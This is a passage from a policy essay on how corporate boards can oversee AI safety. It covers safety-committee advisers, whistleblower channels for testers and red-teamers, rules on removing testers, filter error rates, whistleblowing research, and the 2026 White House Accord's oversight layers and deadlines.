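The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan has useful experience of how a heavily regulated industry tests dangerous products, but neither man is an AI researcher. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its committee had more AI expertise because its chair, Zico Kolter, was a professor of machine learning.

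Even an expert chair has a full-time job elsewhere, but an adviser who works for the committee could rerun a tester's prompts, check whether 20 attempts were enough to support a claim, and tell directors which questions management hadn't answered. The director Labenz contacted instead sought information from the team that Labenz had criticised.

Good advisers may be hard to find, because many people with the right knowledge work for a competitor, own shares in a developer or would like a job at one. The committee should ask its adviser to disclose any financial ties. It should also keep receiving the testers' own words, because an adviser can become one more person who shortens the warning. US law gives audit committees the right to hire advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee has no equivalent right, so the board has to put one in the committee's charter, with a budget that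 management can't cut.

### Controlling the channel and the removals

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires audit committees to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees, as National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers “reflects a positive feedback culture”* points out. The rule applies to listed companies. Boards don't have to extend it to AI safety, but a board could easily make its safety committee responsible for setting up similar procedures for safety complaints.

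The committee would approve the appointment of whoever runs the channel, set the deadlines and have access to a log of every concern. Any report about a senior executive would go to the committee automatically. Large British banks offer a partial model. Since 2016, they have had to make a non-executive director the "whistleblowers' champion", who is responsible for the independence of the reporting system but doesn't handle individual cases.

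Directors should not investigate every complaint themselves, because they would do it slowly and probably badly. They could also reveal a tester's identity by asking questions that only that person's report would prompt. The committee should make sure that someone competent handles each report and that nobody with a stake in the outcome can suppress it.

A committee can still lose a concern if the company removes the tester before anyone has dealt with it. The company should therefore need the committee's approval to permanently remove any tester with an open concern, including a contractor it wants to send back to the agency. Since 2013, European Union law has similarly barred banks from removing their head of risk without approval from the supervisory side of the board.

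A tester who expects to lose her job could file a concern just to delay her dismissal, and a real leak could continue while part-time directors arranged a meeting. Management should therefore be free to suspend access at once, while the committee, or an outside lawyer working for it, decides within perhaps ten working days whether the suspension can become permanent. The reviewer would compare the tester's treatment with that of colleagues who had broken the same rule, and wouldn't have to rule on whether her concern was right.

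If OpenAI had had such a rule in October 2026, someone outside management would have had to examine the evidence against Balesni, Korbak and Wang, as long as their concerns counted as open. Whether OpenAI's directors approved the dismissals isn't public. A review beforehand could have protected both the researchers and OpenAI, which could then have said that an independent person had checked its reasons.

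An approval rule is least effective for outside red-teamers, because a company can stop inviting them. The committee can cover them by asking for the names of those who raised a concern in the past year and haven't worked on a model since.

### How strict the filter should be

The committee also has to decide how much the staff who run the channel should hold back. Suppose testers raise 200 concerns a year, of which 4 are serious. A strict filter passes on 75% of the serious concerns and 5% of the others. In an average year, the committee receives 3 serious concerns and about 10 others, and misses 1 serious one.

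A looser filter passes on 95% of serious concerns and 20% of the others. The committee now receives about 43 concerns and misses a serious one only once in five years on average. A third option is to keep the strict filter but let testers appeal directly to the committee. The table assumes that testers appeal half the time when the filter stops a serious concern and 10% of the time when it stops any other.

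| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Concerns the committee receives each year | Serious concerns lost each year, on average | Chance of losing at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 13 | 1 | 68% |
| Strict filter with a right of appeal | 32 | 0.5 | 41% |
| Looser filter | 43 | 0.2 | 19% |

The looser filter gives the committee 30 more concerns to read a year. At half an hour each, these take every member about 15 hours and include 0.8 additional serious concerns. This looks worthwhile if a serious concern could mean many deaths.

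The calculation assumes that directors read the 43rd concern as carefully as the first. Nearly a quarter of the concerns that pass the strict filter are serious, but with the looser filter it is about one in eleven, and directors may start to skim. If they recognised 95% of the serious concerns among 13 but only 75% among 43, they would catch 2.85 a year with either filter, despite the extra reading. An adviser who reads the larger pile first and puts the most worrying concerns on top could prevent this, as long as the directors can still see the rest.

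A real board doesn't know its filter's error rates. It can ask the adviser to reread some rejected concerns, but a small random sample will probably miss any serious ones. Under the strict filter, about 187 concerns never reach the committee and on average only one of them is serious, so a sample of 20 has roughly an 11% chance of including it. The adviser would do better to start with rejected concerns about an imminent release and those whose rejection the tester disputed.

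### Whether more reports mean more trouble

A rising number of concerns is not necessarily a sign that the company is getting worse, though directors may take it as one. The best evidence for this comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the study of nearly two million internal reports that AIWI cites. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

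*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier draft of the professors' paper, which covered just over 900 companies. The draft compared companies whose use of the reporting system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a group is spread. The heavier users had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

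The companies with the most reports did not have more lawsuits, which suggests that reports don't simply reflect how much is going wrong. Stubben and Welch also found no sign that these companies' employees complained more often to regulators. They think internal reports let managers deal with problems before they become expensive.

The figures don't prove this, because the heavier users were also older and more profitable, and their managers were less protected from shareholders. Any of these differences might explain why the heavier users had fewer lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems to more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The reports covered accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to warnings about what an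 AI model might do.

Stubben and Welch (2018) reported in Harvard Business Review that many executive teams had a "goal" of receiving no reports, which a company can achieve by not telling anyone that its reporting system exists. They also found that fast-growing companies used their systems less, and the leading AI developers are growing extremely fast. A board that hears no concerns from several hundred testers should first ask whether the testers know where to report them.

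According to National Law Review, the study also found value in reports with few details, because some people send a vague first message to test whether they can trust the recipient. A red-teamer who writes only that "something is wrong with the biology tests" may be doing this, so the staff who run the channel should ask her a question before closing the case.

A reporting channel can also do harm if nothing happens to the people it exposes. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory study of systems that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which it describes as the usual practice. It warns that a reporting system may make a company look compliant when misconduct is common there. This gives directors a reason to ask what the company changed after each report, as well as how many reports it received.

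### The White House Accord

Some of the largest developers have now promised to involve their boards. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, and that nobody can enforce the agreement in court.

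The one-page Accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee oversees all this. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and is responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

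The Accord requires more than some of the companies' own frameworks did. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, for example, gave Alphabet's directors no specific step to take, whereas the Accord gives them a committee and ongoing reports. Directors will also hear from at least one outsider. Once a committee has received a bad report, its members would find it hard to tell a Delaware court that they hadn't known about the problem.

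But none of the four layers gives an individual tester a way to reach the committee. A contractor's concern would get there only if the internal team or the auditor chose to include it. The Accord also doesn't set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and might profit from stricter rules, but it does matter who chooses the auditor. At a listed company, the audit committee appoints the financial auditor and sets its fee. The safety committee should do the same for the AI auditor, since the Gujarat experiment suggests that an auditor chosen and paid by the company it inspects has reason to go easy on it.

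*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) raises a broader objection, arguing that under a voluntary system, developers share only what they want to share. It points out that OpenAI's president signed the Accord two days before the company dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang. The signing and the dismissals contradict each other only if OpenAI dismissed the three for sharing information with evaluators, which the company disputes. But Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, drew a similar lesson from their time on the board, writing in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

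#### What the signatories have done since

The companies had no public deadlines until 3 December, when their representatives met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates the White House then announced:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls |
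| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them. The wording about the committee is the weakest, since the companies only "will aim" to have it meet. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the committee may meet a month later, before the auditor has found anything. A first meeting could still be useful if the directors used it to decide who can contact them and what they expect to receive.

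Anthropic and OpenAI already had board safety committees by early December, and both had given outside evaluators access. Neither is known to have said whether those evaluators count as its auditor under the Accord. Apollo, for example, would be hard to count as one if it sees only one part of one model's training. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't name an auditor or a committee member at any of the companies.

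### What to ask for each quarter

Welch said in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right* that boards should demand data on internal reporting and see it alongside other measures of business performance. SB 53's quarterly briefings leave out contractors and outside red-teamers, so a safety committee could ask for the following figures. The staff who run the reporting channel should send them directly to the committee.

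| Figure | What should prompt a question |
|---|---|
| Concerns received, split by employees, contractors, red-teamers and evaluators, with the number of people in each group | One group raises none |
| Concerns that staff closed without telling the committee, with the reasons | Many of them concern the same release or the same manager |
| Time from a tester's first report to a substantive answer, including the longest case | The answer came after the release |
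| Releases that went ahead while a tester still objected | The board papers didn't include the objection |
| Severe findings that staff marked as fixed, and how many the original tester has retested | Fixes that only the team responsible has checked |
| Evaluators' requests that the company refused, and redactions that weakened a conclusion | The same subject comes up repeatedly |
| Decisions that changed because of a concern | None for several quarters |
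| Testers who lost access or weren't invited back within a year of raising a concern, compared with those who raised none | A clear gap between the two groups |

The last row will involve small numbers, so the committee should read it with some care. Suppose that 3 of the 20 testers who raised a concern (15%) lost their access within a year, compared with 8 of the 200 who didn't raise one (4%). If raising a concern made no difference and everyone faced a 4% risk, the chance of three or more of the 20 losing access would still be about 4%. That result would be a good reason for the committee to have someone independent read the three files, though it wouldn't prove retaliation, especially as people who raise concerns may differ from their colleagues in other ways.
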